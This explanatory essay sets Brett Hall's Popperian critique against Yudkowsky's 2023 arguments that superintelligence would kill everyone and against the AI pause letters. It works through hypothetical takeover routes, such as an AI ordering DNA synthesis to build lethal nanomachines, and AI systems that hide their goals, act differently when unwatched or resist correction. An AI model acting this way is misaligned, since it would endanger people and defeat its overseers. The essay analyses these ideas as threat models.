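# Brett Hall's responses to Eliezer Yudkowsky and the 2023 AI pause calls

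## The 2023 warnings and the critic who answered them

Brett Hall hosts ToKCast, a podcast on the ideas of the physicist David Deutsch. In early 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), warned in podcasts and in TIME magazine that an AI much more capable than people, built with anything like present methods, would kill everyone on Earth. In the same weeks, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Hall responded by calling AI doom a prophecy and a form of pessimism. Much of his disagreement with Yudkowsky about AI comes from their disagreement about what knowledge is and how anyone gets it.

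### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky has worked since 2001 on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. TIME's author note, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, describes him as widely regarded as a founder of the field. He put his case to a general audience three times in under six weeks. Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast, released the episode *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023) on 20 February. TIME published his op-ed on 29 March, and the next day he recorded a long interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

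Yudkowsky was warning about superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than any human at every intellectual task. When the Bankless hosts asked how worried people should be about ChatGPT itself, he answered "Zero". He compared superintelligence to the chess engine Stockfish, whose moves no human player can improve on. A superintelligence, he argued, would have the same advantage over all of humanity in every field. Nobody could predict its moves, since anyone who could would be equally clever, but people could still predict that it would win.

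The first of the argument's three steps is that capability is growing faster than understanding. Large language models learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Engineers train them by gradient descent, a procedure that adjusts billions of numbers little by little until the errors shrink. The resulting system works, but the engineers can't explain why. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that AI had needed more than sixty years to reach its present abilities, and that making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least half as long. No one can calculate beforehand where the dangerous threshold lies, either. He told Bankless to imagine a substance that spits out gold as the pile grows, until at some unknown size it sets fire to the atmosphere. He singled out the ability to write the next AI as one threshold, because each improvement would then help produce the next. To show how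 fast such jumps can be, he pointed to the board game Go, where programs went from competing with professionals to challenging and beating the world champion in about a year. He acknowledged that the Go programs did not improve themselves. He gave no date for superintelligence and, when asked how close it was, said he had no way of knowing.

The second step in Yudkowsky's argument is that training does not let the makers choose what a system wants. He cites evolution as evidence. Natural selection optimised the human line solely for passing on genes, over millions of generations, yet people had no concept of a gene until scientists worked one out. They had drives that happened to lead to children in the ancestral environment, and in a new environment the same drives lead to contraception and ice cream. Gradient descent also rewards outward behaviour, and he expects it to leave equally odd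 drives behind. He says nobody knows how to get a powerful AI to do even a morally neutral task, such as copying a strawberry cell for cell, without wrecking the world as a side effect.

On Bankless, Yudkowsky drew a modest conclusion from the analogy, that no law of physics or mathematics guarantees that a system optimised for a goal will come to want that goal. This shows that alignment is not automatic, but to conclude that failure is nearly certain he needs a further premise, that the space of possible minds is enormous, the friendly ones occupy a small part of it, and nobody knows how to aim for that part. Patel challenged this premise by saying that models learn from human writing, so they might start out with something like human psychology. Yudkowsky replied that an actor who plays a character does not become that character, and that a system able to predict everybody on the internet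 is not much like any one of them. He allowed that human text might make a good outcome ten times more likely, but said the probability would still be almost zero. Patel answered that being wary is different from having no hope. They disagreed about the starting probability, for which Yudkowsky offered an intuition about the breadth of mind space but no derivation.

The third step is that people would not survive a much smarter system with goals of its own. The system would be indifferent to them, not malicious. As Yudkowsky put it in TIME, "you are made of atoms it can use for something else". He argues that for almost any goal, some arrangement of matter serves it better than one that contains people and their farms, and that a system that outperforms humanity at everything will get the arrangement it prefers. He sketched one way this could happen on Bankless. The AI emails DNA sequences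 to a commercial laboratory and pays somebody to mix the resulting proteins, which produces microscopic self-copying machines that kill everyone at the same moment. This was only the plan he could think of himself, and his conclusion does not depend on it.

Patel suggested that a system built to predict people might keep some alive as a source of data. Yudkowsky answered that there would be nothing to predict if no people were left, and that each added detail makes a story less likely. The point about detail is fair, but it applies to elaborate stories in which humans die as well as those in which they survive. His case therefore rests on the claim that extinction is what happens by default, unless someone arranges otherwise. A reader who thinks survival is the default will ask him to explain in detail how extinction would happen.

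In the op-ed, Yudkowsky added that humanity would get no second attempt after a failure. He told Bankless that his view was not the consensus and that a good outcome "looks like me being wrong". The closest he came to a formal forecast was that superintelligence would kill everyone before lesser AI systems had killed a million people.

### Two different demands

The Future of Life Institute dates its letter 22 March 2023, but Yudkowsky wrote in his op-ed of 29 March that it was published that day. The Quebec research institute Mila, in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), also says its founder signed on 29 March. Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari signed too, and the letter eventually had 31,810 signatories.

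The signatories wanted a pause of at least six months in which no AI lab would train a system more powerful than GPT-4, the model OpenAI had released that month. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors. If the labs could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The protocols were to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research would continue. The Future of Life Institute also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, legal liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research.

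The letter combined worries about propaganda and lost jobs with worries about losing control of civilisation to machines. In *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi regretted this because the two call for very different remedies, though he thought the mixture was deliberate and still supported the letter. He expected a six-month pause to make very little difference to the pace of progress, but he valued it because labs that had managed to stop together once would find it easier to do so later, when it mattered more. His main worry was that the letter required confidence in advance that a system's effects would be positive, a test that hardly any new technology could pass.

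Yudkowsky did not sign the letter. He wrote in TIME that a six-month moratorium was better than none and that he respected those who had signed. But he thought the letter understated the danger and asked "for too little to solve it", and he knew of no plan by which a six-month pause would save anyone. He proposed an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. States would shut down the large computing clusters, cap the computing power anyone could use to train a model, and lower the cap as training methods grew more efficient. They would also track every specialised chip sold. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, he wrote, the members should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of a nuclear exchange.

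That last passage drew accusations that Yudkowsky wanted nuclear strikes, and within two days he had added two clarifications. He wrote that a treaty, like every law, rests on force, and that an honest advocate says so. He was asking the allies to accept the risk of nuclear retaliation, but he still opposed using nuclear weapons first. He also said that he did not expect any government to adopt the plan. In the Patel interview, he said that alignment would not be solved in a few years, so he had a slim hope of using the time gained by a pause to make people more intelligent first.

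The two demands differ enough that an objection to one may not apply to the other. The objection that six months is too short to achieve anything applies to the letter, and Yudkowsky had made it himself. The objection to airstrikes applies to the op-ed, since the letter asked first for a voluntary pause and named government action only as a fallback. Someone who argues that no AI will ever turn on humanity has answered Yudkowsky, but not the signatories' concerns about propaganda and jobs. It was also possible to support both demands. Nate Soares of MIRI signed the letter as a step in the right direction, though Zvi reports that he agreed more with Yudkowsky's piece.

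### Brett Hall and ToKCast

Hall came to the subject from teaching and philosophy. According to his author note, he studied physics and the philosophy of science at the University of New South Wales and holds further qualifications in astronomy and teaching from other Australian universities. He describes his podcast, *ToKCast* (short for "Theory of Knowledge-Cast"), as primarily about Deutsch's work and related matters, such as Karl Popper's theory of knowledge. Deutsch works at Oxford on the quantum theory of computation, and the podcaster Tim Ferriss (2023) introduced him as an advocate of Popper's philosophy.

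In most of ToKCast, Hall reads passages aloud from a chapter of one of Deutsch's two books, *The Fabric of Reality* and *The Beginning of Infinity*, and comments on them, often at greater length than the passages themselves. According to the episode list in Hall (2020), he was on the sixth chapter of *The Beginning of Infinity* in December 2018. By May 2026, ToKCast had reached 262 episodes and was on the thirteenth chapter of *The Fabric of Reality*. Other episodes cover economics, morality and current affairs. On 8 April 2023, ten days after Yudkowsky's op-ed, ToKCast released an episode on ChatGPT and the prospects for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.

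Hall reached a larger audience through Naval Ravikant, an investor who co-founded the start-up site AngelList. Ravikant had found Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity* difficult and used Hall's podcast to get through it, as he explains in *Nullius in Verba* (2021). He then invited Hall onto his own show to work through the book with him. Hall published *Ep 100* (2021), a long conversation with Deutsch, that December, and he and Ravikant interviewed Deutsch together for Ravikant's *David Deutsch* (2023).

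Hall's view in these conversations already conflicted with Yudkowsky's, more than a year before the op-ed. Yudkowsky treats general intelligence as a matter of degree, with chimpanzees below humans and room for something above humans. In Naval's *The Beginning of Infinity, Part 2* (2021), Hall accepted a continuum from bacteria to chimpanzees but said humans are not on it, following Deutsch's idea that people can in principle understand anything that can be understood.

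### Popper and Bayes

Hall starts from critical rationalism, Popper's view that knowledge grows by guessing and then criticising the guesses, never by deriving theories from data. No amount of evidence can show that a theory is true. A theory counts as knowledge as long as it survives attempts to refute it. Hall told Naval that the aim is to find and correct errors without end. When two theories compete, scientists look for a crucial experiment, whose result will rule out at least one of them.

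Yudkowsky starts from Bayesian reasoning, which means holding beliefs as probabilities and revising them by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. The rule is Bayes' theorem. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a hypothesis H after seeing evidence E equals the probability of E if H is true, times the earlier probability of H, divided by the overall probability of E. If there are only two theories, both equally probable at first, and an observation is four times as likely under the first as under the second, the probability of the first rises from 50 to 80 per cent. If the second theory had ruled out the observation, its probability would fall to zero. In *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes' Theorem*, Yudkowsky concluded from cases like the last that Popper had described an extreme instance of a more general rule,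 in which refutation is very strong evidence, confirmation is weaker evidence, and both obey the same formula.

Hall's favourite counterexample is gravity. He told Naval that every experiment before 1919 agreed with Newton, so a Bayesian should have grown more and more confident in Newton's theory and been most confident on the day before its refutation. In fact, astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit. A Bayesian could also reply, in principle, that most of the old observations were almost as probable under Einstein's theory as under Newton's. They therefore gave hardly any reason to prefer Newton to Einstein, and favoured Newton only over rivals that had predicted something else. But nobody before Einstein could assign a probability to general relativity, because nobody had thought of it, and Bayes' theorem does not produce new theories. Hall made that point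 in the same conversation, and it is the stronger part of his objection.

Some statisticians think the opposition between Popper and Bayes is overdrawn. In *Gathering of philosophers and physicists unaware of modern reconciliation of Bayes*, Andrew Gelman (2015) rejected the claim that Bayesian confirmation had replaced Popper, and he holds that the two can be reconciled. Hall also accepts some uses of Bayes. He had told Naval that people use the formula all the time in perfectly legitimate ways, and in September 2023 he spent an episode distinguishing the theorem, the statistical methods, the style of reasoning and the theory of knowledge. He objects to the theory of knowledge, and said that Bayesian reasoning can at best show that somebody is more confident in one theory than in another. Yudkowsky used probability in the way Hall disputes when he told Patel that more than half of his probability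 lay on the world surviving GPT-5.

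## Is the prediction of AI doom an unfalsifiable prophecy?

Hall called AI doom a prophecy before the op-ed and the open letter appeared. On 24 February 2023, four days after Bankless released its interview with Yudkowsky, he wrote on Twitter that pessimism is "a natural consequence of prophecy". He used the word to mean trying to predict the growth of knowledge, which is inherently unpredictable, and described "AGI Doomerism" as a particularly egregious kind that was gaining ground. The post, preserved on the link-sharing site upcarta, recommended Tom Howard's article *AGI Doomers, Not AGI, Will Doom Us All*, published the day before.

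A prophecy in this sense is a claim about the future that depends on knowledge nobody has yet created. A follower of Popper can also complain that a claim is unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation could count against it. These are different complaints, though people often confuse them. A fortune-teller who names the date of a flood has made a prophecy, but it is falsifiable because the date could pass without a flood.

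### Hall's record from 2023 onwards

Hall returned to AI several times on his podcast that spring, usually in response to somebody other than Yudkowsky. According to the episode notes of ToKCast (2023), in a livestream on 14 March (episode 179) he spent about the first twenty minutes on a question about *The Trouble with AI*, an episode of Sam Harris's podcast with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. On 29 March, the day TIME published Yudkowsky's op-ed, Hall released *An Overview of Optimism*, a digest of all his earlier episodes. The conversation with Ravikant and others about ChatGPT and AGI followed on 8 April (episode 186). On 21 April (episode 188) he analysed a television interview about AI with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had made the danger widely known.

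Hall discussed prediction itself on 23 August (episode 195), in a commentary on a paper by Deutsch. His chapter headings included "Predictions are not always possible" and "Obsession with guessing the future is irrational". The episode on Bayesianism (198) came three weeks later. In November, his long interview with the physicist Chiara Marletto included a chapter of about five minutes headed "The AI Apocalypse?". In his notes to an episode of May 2024, he wrote that the urge to know the future sometimes divides optimism from pessimism.

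There is no known direct reply by Hall to Yudkowsky, the op-ed or the letter. That is weak evidence that none exists, because most of what he has said on the subject is audio.

Hall's longest critique of this kind of forecast is a later video series, *AI 2027 Analysis*. *AI 2027* is a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by Daniel Kokotajlo. It narrates a few years of AI development and, according to Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, culminates in superhuman agents that can take control from humanity. An admirer of Deutsch and Hall restated the case against the scenario in an Effective Altruism Forum essay, *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, written with the help of a language model. The admirer borrows many of Hall's examples but rejects what the essay describes as his habit of attributing cynical motives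 to the other side. The essay is evidence of how a sympathetic viewer understood the series, but its wording is not Hall's. The essay's main claim is that forecasting the creation of knowledge is impossible in principle, however statistical the forecast looks, and that Popper proved this.

### Popper's argument

Popper's target was historicism, his name for the belief that scientific laws of history let people foretell its course. Marxism was his main example. He thought that his early arguments had shown historicism to be a poor method without refuting it, and he offered the refutation in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* outlines the proof:

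1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of human history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of human history.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. To predict the content of a discovery, a person must already have made it. A physicist who could state the content of general relativity in 1900, for example, would have discovered it before Einstein. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the general principle that no scientific predictor, "human or otherwise", can predict its own future results.

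In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch turned this into a distinction between prediction, which follows from a good explanation, and prophecy, which claims to know what nobody can know yet. He adds that prophecy is biased towards pessimism, and Hall's post makes the same point. This is presumably because a forecaster can see today's problems but not the solutions that nobody has thought of yet. But discoveries also create dangers. Nobody listing the world's dangers in 1900 could have included the hydrogen bomb, so a forecast made then would have been too optimistic on that point. Ignorance of future knowledge is therefore as good a reason to distrust forecasts of safety as forecasts of doom.

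Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* attacks the second step. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later but do not know now, then it is true by definition that nobody has it now. A professor could similarly tell a class that they will get some exam questions wrong because nobody can know the answers they do not know, but this would not show that there are any questions they cannot answer. The article concedes that unforeseen discoveries will probably continue to shape history, but this is a conjecture from experience, whereas Popper had claimed a logical proof. It also mentions the milder objection that people can sometimes foresee the general shape of a discovery. Some people in the early twentieth century expected television without knowing how to build one.

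*Mises Wire* adds that even if Popper's argument is sound, it shows only that nobody can know all the important developments in advance, and some may still be knowable. A Popperian can reply that an unforeseen discovery might overturn any particular forecast. This reply works mainly against forecasts of things that people could learn to prevent. Yudkowsky's forecast is one of these, because a reliable method of alignment would save everyone he expects to die.

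### The chess reply

Most predictions in science are conditional. For example, water will boil if it is heated to a certain temperature at a certain pressure. Popper accepted conditional predictions about society too, and denied only that anyone could turn them into an unconditional forecast of history. Astronomers do predict eclipses unconditionally, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper thought they could do so only because the solar system is stationary, repetitive and isolated, and that human society is none of these.

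Yudkowsky claims that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone dies. He also claims that somebody will build it before anyone learns how to align it. The first claim mostly avoids Popper's argument, because it assumes roughly present knowledge of alignment. The second does not, because it forecasts which of two discoveries will come first when the content of both is unknown. Yudkowsky needs both claims to predict that everyone will die. To argue for a halt, he needs only the first claim and a fair chance that the second is true. A halt would be pointless if he thought the outcome was fixed.

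A Popperian can still object to the conditional claim on the grounds that a superintelligence would create knowledge of its own. Hall titled another chapter of his August 2023 episode "We cannot predict the output of a creative entity". Yudkowsky's comparison with Stockfish partly answers this objection, since a player can foresee that Stockfish will win without foreseeing its moves. Even if nobody can foresee what a superintelligence will do, it does not follow that nobody can foresee how things will end, so Hall's heading alone does not defeat the forecast.

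But the chess forecast depends on knowledge that Yudkowsky doesn't have about superintelligence. Players know that Stockfish will win because they have watched it win a huge number of games under rules that never change, which makes chess more like the solar system than like history. They also know that it plays to win and that its win is their loss, whereas people disagree about what goals a superintelligence would have. The starting position matters too, since a strong player who begins a queen ahead can beat an engine that would crush them in an even game. Yudkowsky fills these gaps with his argument about unintended drives. If that argument is a good explanation, the conditional claim is a prediction by Deutsch's own standard, but the comparison with chess can't substitute for a good explanation.

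The charge of prophecy is therefore a valid objection to a flat statement that everyone is going to die, but not a general answer to the warning. The rest of the dispute is about whether Yudkowsky's explanation is good, which Popper's argument about future knowledge can't settle.

### What would count against each side

The conditional claim is logically falsifiable, because it would be false if somebody built a superintelligence by present methods and people were still alive some years later. But nobody wants to run that test, and if the claim is true, nobody would survive to record the result. The practical question is whether anything could count against the claim beforehand.

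The same question applies to Hall's side. The admirer's essay claims that language models cannot originate new explanations through scaling alone. The stronger claim that language models will never create explanations is easier to test, because one clear counterexample would refute it and looking for one is safe. The table lists some observations that could count against each claim and how a determined defender might reply.

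| Claim | What could count against it beforehand | How a defender could explain it away |
|---|---|---|
| If anyone builds superintelligence by present methods, everyone dies | Engineers state in advance which goals a training method will produce, and the systems keep to those goals in unfamiliar situations as they grow more capable | The systems are still below the dangerous threshold |
| | Researchers read a system's goals from its internal workings, and blind tests with deliberately planted goals confirm the readings | A more capable system would learn to hide its goals |
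| | Systems that outperform people in most fields accept correction for years, even when they could resist | They are waiting until resistance is sure to succeed |
| Language models will never create explanations | A model proposes an explanation absent from its training data, and it survives a crucial experiment that its rivals fail | The model only recombined what people had written |
| | A model finds a problem nobody had noticed and solves it without a person choosing the question | The people who trained it supplied the interest in such problems |

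Scientists make moves like those in the last column all the time, and sometimes they are right to. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, the astronomers Adams and Leverrier kept the theory and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. Galle then found Neptune where they had calculated it would be. Popper admired this as a severe test that Newton's theory passed. The philosopher Imre Lakatos, whose criticism the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* sets out, argued that if Galle had found nothing, astronomers would have blamed the atmosphere, or an asteroid belt in the way, and kept the theory. Lakatos concluded that a "protective belt" of extra assumptions shields every major theory, and that no single observation overturns one.

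Proposing Neptune was respectable because it gave astronomers somewhere new to look. Some replies in the table also lead to tests. If capable systems hide their goals, weaker systems should sometimes behave differently when they have evidence that nobody is watching, and researchers can check for that. The reply that systems are below the threshold is worse. Yudkowsky says nobody can calculate where the threshold lies, so a defender can use this reply after every good result. On the other side, "it only recombined" can't be tested until somebody says, before seeing the output, what would count as new. AI systems have now proved famous open conjectures, so anyone who holds the "never" claim also has to say whether such a proof can be an explanation.

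Bayes' theorem gives the same complaint a numerical form. Suppose somebody thinks the conditional claim is 50 per cent likely, and that present systems would behave well with probability 0.90 if it is true and 0.95 if it is false. Good behaviour then lowers the probability of the claim only to about 49 per cent. If the claim's defenders had given good behaviour a probability of 0.30, the same observation would lower it to 24 per cent. Evidence that defenders and opponents of a claim equally expect does not test it, whichever philosophy of science one prefers. Yudkowsky took some risk of being proved wrong when he told Bankless that superintelligence would kill everyone before lesser AI had killed a million people. A disaster caused by lesser AI could refute that prediction, though a peaceful decade could not.

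### Whether a probability of doom means anything

In November 2024, Ben Chugg and Vaden Masrani, hosts of *Increments*, a podcast sympathetic to Popper, debated such numbers with Liron Shapira, host of *Doom Debates*. They covered Popper versus Bayes, whether it makes sense to put numbers on all one's beliefs, and whether AI doom was worth worrying about. Chugg and Masrani said they got only about halfway through the first subject and would need a second debate.

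The texts they listed for listeners included a post by Masrani about Cox's theorem and Yudkowsky's talk of "Laws of Rationality". Cox's theorem is roughly that if a reasoner represents the plausibility of every statement by a single real number, and the numbers meet certain consistency conditions, then the numbers must follow the rules of probability. Bayesians take this to mean that probability is the only consistent way to handle uncertainty. A Popperian can accept the theorem but reject the assumption that reasoners represent plausibility with numbers. People may have no number in mind for whether AI will kill everyone, only arguments they find better or worse.

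Masrani also supplied slides on content and probability, a contrast that goes back to Popper. For any two statements A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

so a theory that says more about the world can never be more probable than a part of it. Newton's law for all bodies is at most as probable as the same law for Jupiter alone, yet physicists wanted the general law. Popper concluded that science seeks theories with a lot of content that survive criticism, and that high probability is the wrong aim. Yudkowsky relies on the same inequality when he says that each added detail makes a story less likely. It counts against a detailed scenario such as *AI 2027* as a literal forecast, though not against the use of one to think through a possibility.

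The practical defence of probabilities is that some forecasters are demonstrably good at assigning them. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. Checking this requires many forecasts whose results are known, so forecasts of human extinction can't be checked this way. Chugg and Masrani also pointed to data suggesting that forecasts lose their calibration more than a year ahead. They cited superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, as putting the probability of doom at about 1 per cent. Yudkowsky thinks doom is nearly certain, and there is no record of past human extinctions to show whether he or the superforecasters are better calibrated.

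A probability between 0 and 100 per cent is also harder to refute than a flat claim. If somebody puts doom at 10 per cent and humanity survives, the forecast has not been refuted. Yudkowsky's near-certainty is easier to refute, which is a merit by Popper's standards. A probability that is hard to refute can still guide action. A 1 per cent chance of eight billion deaths is eighty million expected deaths, so anyone who accepts even the superforecasters' figure as a real probability has a reason to pay for precautions. Someone who thinks the number is meaningless can still want precautions, but has to argue for them by explaining the danger.

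### What successful forecasts show

Critics of *AI 2027* need to deal with Kokotajlo's record. In 2021 he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a forecast of the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got nearly all of it right, though this judgment is not independent, since the blog's writer, Scott Alexander, helped write the scenario. The misses it lists include American limits on chip exports to China and the first AI victory over people at the board game Diplomacy, both of which came in late 2022, well before Kokotajlo expected them. The blog also hedged the new scenario's date with the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". AXRP's *50* (2026), an interview with the co-author Eli Lifland, covers why the scenario has two endings. Two endings and a movable date make it less like the historicism Popper attacked, in which one outcome is inevitable. The admirer's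 essay replies that changing only the date still assumes inevitability, which is a fair answer to the subtitle but not to the second ending.

There are also trends to consider. The AI evaluator METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR reported in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, that the horizon of the leading models had been doubling about every seven months since 2019 and had reached about an hour. If H₀ is the horizon at the start, that trend gives a horizon after t months of

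H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/7)

which is about 3.3 times longer after a year.

Anyone who extends this curve successfully has predicted something about the growth of knowledge without knowing what the engineers will discover. That refutes the essay's claim that any attempt to specify the trajectory of technology is prophecy. It doesn't refute Popper, who accepted that trends exist and are useful to watch but insisted that a trend is not a law. A trend holds only while the conditions behind it last, and it needs its own explanation. The formula doesn't include chips, money or training methods, so it can't predict a shortage of any of them or the discovery of a much better method. It also measures what systems can do, not which goals they will pursue, so even a perfect forecast of time horizons would neither support nor weaken Yudkowsky's conditional claim.

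Skilled forecasters have also misjudged the speed of AI progress. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Chugg and Masrani listed among their references, superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave an 8.6 per cent chance. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores.

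This forecasting error fits Popper's view that people cannot foresee the growth of knowledge, but it gives little support to the hope that unpredictability makes the danger remote, because both groups underestimated how far AI would advance and how soon. It also makes the superforecasters' 1 per cent estimate somewhat less reassuring, although a group can misjudge the speed of AI progress and still be right that AI will not kill everyone.

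## Is it pessimism to call for a pause?

Yudkowsky is plainly a pessimist in the ordinary sense of someone who expects things to go badly. Hall uses the word in a sense he takes from Deutsch, for whom optimism and pessimism are views about what knowledge can do, not forecasts.

### Optimism and precaution

Deutsch's principle of optimism, from *The Beginning of Infinity*, is that all evils come from insufficient knowledge. He argues that for any change somebody might want to make to the physical world, such as curing a disease or deflecting an asteroid, either a law of nature forbids it or people can bring it about once they know how. These are the only two possibilities, because if a change stayed out of reach whatever anyone knew, that would be a regularity of nature, and so a law.

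In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, the podcaster Walker called Deutsch's case for the Enlightenment the most compelling from first principles and Pinker's the strongest empirical one. A defence based on good trends weakens if those trends reverse. Deutsch's principle is compatible with any amount of disaster, since people may not find the knowledge they need in time.

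By this standard, Yudkowsky is not a pessimist about alignment. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of his reasons for expecting catastrophe, he wrote that nothing about the problem is impossible in principle. He thought people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple methods that had turned out to work. He and Deutsch agree that what is missing is knowledge. Yudkowsky expects that knowledge to come too late, which is consistent with the principle of optimism.

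The charge of pessimism makes more sense as a criticism of policy. Deutsch calls the precautionary principle, the rule of avoiding everything not known to be safe, "blind pessimism". Governments often mean something milder by the principle. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, for example, they agreed only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Deutsch objects to the strict version because the familiar way of doing things isn't known to be safe either, since ships of old and proven design also sink. He argues that protection against any disaster, foreseen or not, requires creating new knowledge, and that if earlier generations had obeyed the rule, there would be no proven designs. He concludes that the harm an innovation can do is finite while the good is potentially unlimited. But he makes an exception for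 innovations that destroy the growth of knowledge, and Yudkowsky believes that superintelligence would be one.

The signatories of the 2023 letter came close to the strict rule when they asked for systems that were safe beyond a reasonable doubt. The Future of Life Institute has since gone further. In a debate featured in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, defended a moratorium on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus and public support. His opponent, Dean Ball, emphasized experimentation and competition, which is closer to Deutsch's view.

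### Hall's rule

Hall released *An Overview of Optimism*, a digest of 183 episodes, on the day of the op-ed. His ToKCast notes to it welcome a new generation of people "coming to optimism in Deutsch's sense". The timing was probably a coincidence, since the notes mention neither the op-ed nor the letter, and the digest would have taken more than a day to make.

In December 2023, Hall devoted episode 201 to conserving the means of error correction. He applied the chapter on the evolution of culture from Deutsch's book to free speech, free trade and democracy, with North Korea, South Korea, China, Japan, Afghanistan and Iraq as case studies. He described free speech as "Error Identification", and his notes end with the heading "Preserve the means of error correction at all costs". The idea comes from Deutsch's imaginary dialogue between Socrates and the god Hermes, which raised the possibility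 that all of morality follows from the rule against destroying the means of correcting mistakes. Hall still held to the idea in April 2026, when his notes to the episode *Objective Morality II*, included in Anghami's listing for *Brett, Naval and more on AI & AGI*, opened with "Do not destroy the means of error correction".

Hall criticized Yudkowsky by name in an October 2025 conference talk, which has a chapter of about eight minutes on him and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the talk's notes, included in ToKCast (2026), Hall complains that Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the *AI 2027* forecasters all assume that AI will create knowledge by some version of Bayesian reasoning. He makes the same complaint about accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible, so his opposition to the doomers doesn't make him an accelerationist. That December he released *OK Doomer!*, a talk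 on AI and pessimism that he had given to trainee surgeons in Sydney.

### The case against a pause

None of these notes mentions a pause in AI training, but the argument against one follows fairly directly from Deutsch. It starts from the point that safety is a kind of knowledge. Engineers learned to build safe boilers partly by studying boilers that had burst. Alignment researchers likewise need capable systems to study, and if nobody builds them, the researchers may end a pause knowing little more than when it began. This argument is weaker against the letter than against the op-ed, because the labs could have spent the letter's six months studying GPT-4, which nobody understood.

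Delay also has victims. The philosopher Max More, in a debate with Yudkowsky that Mindplex's *An extropian festival* describes, argued that everyone alive is dying of ageing and that AGI could help to prevent it. It is possible to put rough numbers on this. If D people die each year, N people are alive, and a pause lasts t years, the pause saves more lives than it costs if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than

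D × t / N

About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. On the very generous assumption that AGI would end all death the day it arrived, 30 million people would die because of a six-month pause, and the pause would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.4 percentage points to save as many. A thirty-year halt, roughly the minimum Yudkowsky thought safety research might need, would have to lower the risk by more than 22 points. Yudkowsky would say a long halt lowers it by far more than that. Someone like Hall, who thinks such probabilities have no basis, can't use the calculation to argue for or against a pause.

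Another worry about a pause is that only careful people would observe it. Readers of Astral Codex Ten argued over whether China would. One thought it might accept a verified mutual pause because it was behind in computing power, but would use the time to catch up unless the pause also covered chipmaking. Another replied that the United States could stay ahead by continuing to improve its own chips. In notes to an August 2023 episode about armed forces, Hall called Chinese and Russian technology a "stolen, poor imitation of Western innovation". If he is right, a Western pause would slow the imitators too, and the worry about rivals is much weaker.

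Other critics of the letter argued from past false alarms. Reason's *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* recalls that a secretary of the Smithsonian Institution expected 75 per cent of animal species to die out before 2000, and that a petroleum geologist expected oil production to peak around 2022, possibly leading to human extinction. These failures are a good reason to ask for arguments instead of authority. But inferring that the next alarm is false because earlier ones were is induction, which Popper rejected, so a Popperian has to examine each alarm on its merits.

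### Motives

Hall also reportedly thinks that some people who want AI slowed down have motives other than safety. The evidence is second-hand, from an admirer who restates Hall's *AI 2027* series in an essay and says that Hall attributes cynical motives to the forecasters. The admirer rejects the charge, having once sincerely held the same fears. An early version of the essay leaned towards the accusation, but a reader who liked the rest of it objected that nearly everyone who wants regulation for safety's sake is a true believer with no money at stake. The admirer agreed and revised the text.

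The remaining argument is that rules that are expensive to follow protect large companies from new competitors, whatever their proposers intend, and that innovation moves to countries with fewer rules. This is a fair objection to licensing schemes, but it does not fit Yudkowsky's proposal, under which the largest labs would have to shut down their biggest training runs first. Kokotajlo has continued to work on policy. Lawfare's *Latest in Podcasts and Multimedia* describes his *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed route to delaying superintelligence.

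### When the first error is fatal

Yudkowsky objects that people can learn by trial and error only if they survive their errors. He wrote in TIME that getting anything right on "the first really critical try" is an extraordinary thing to ask of scientists and engineers. People correct errors by trying something, noticing that it has gone wrong and changing it. They can't do that if a superintelligence with the wrong goals has killed everyone or taken away their power to make changes.

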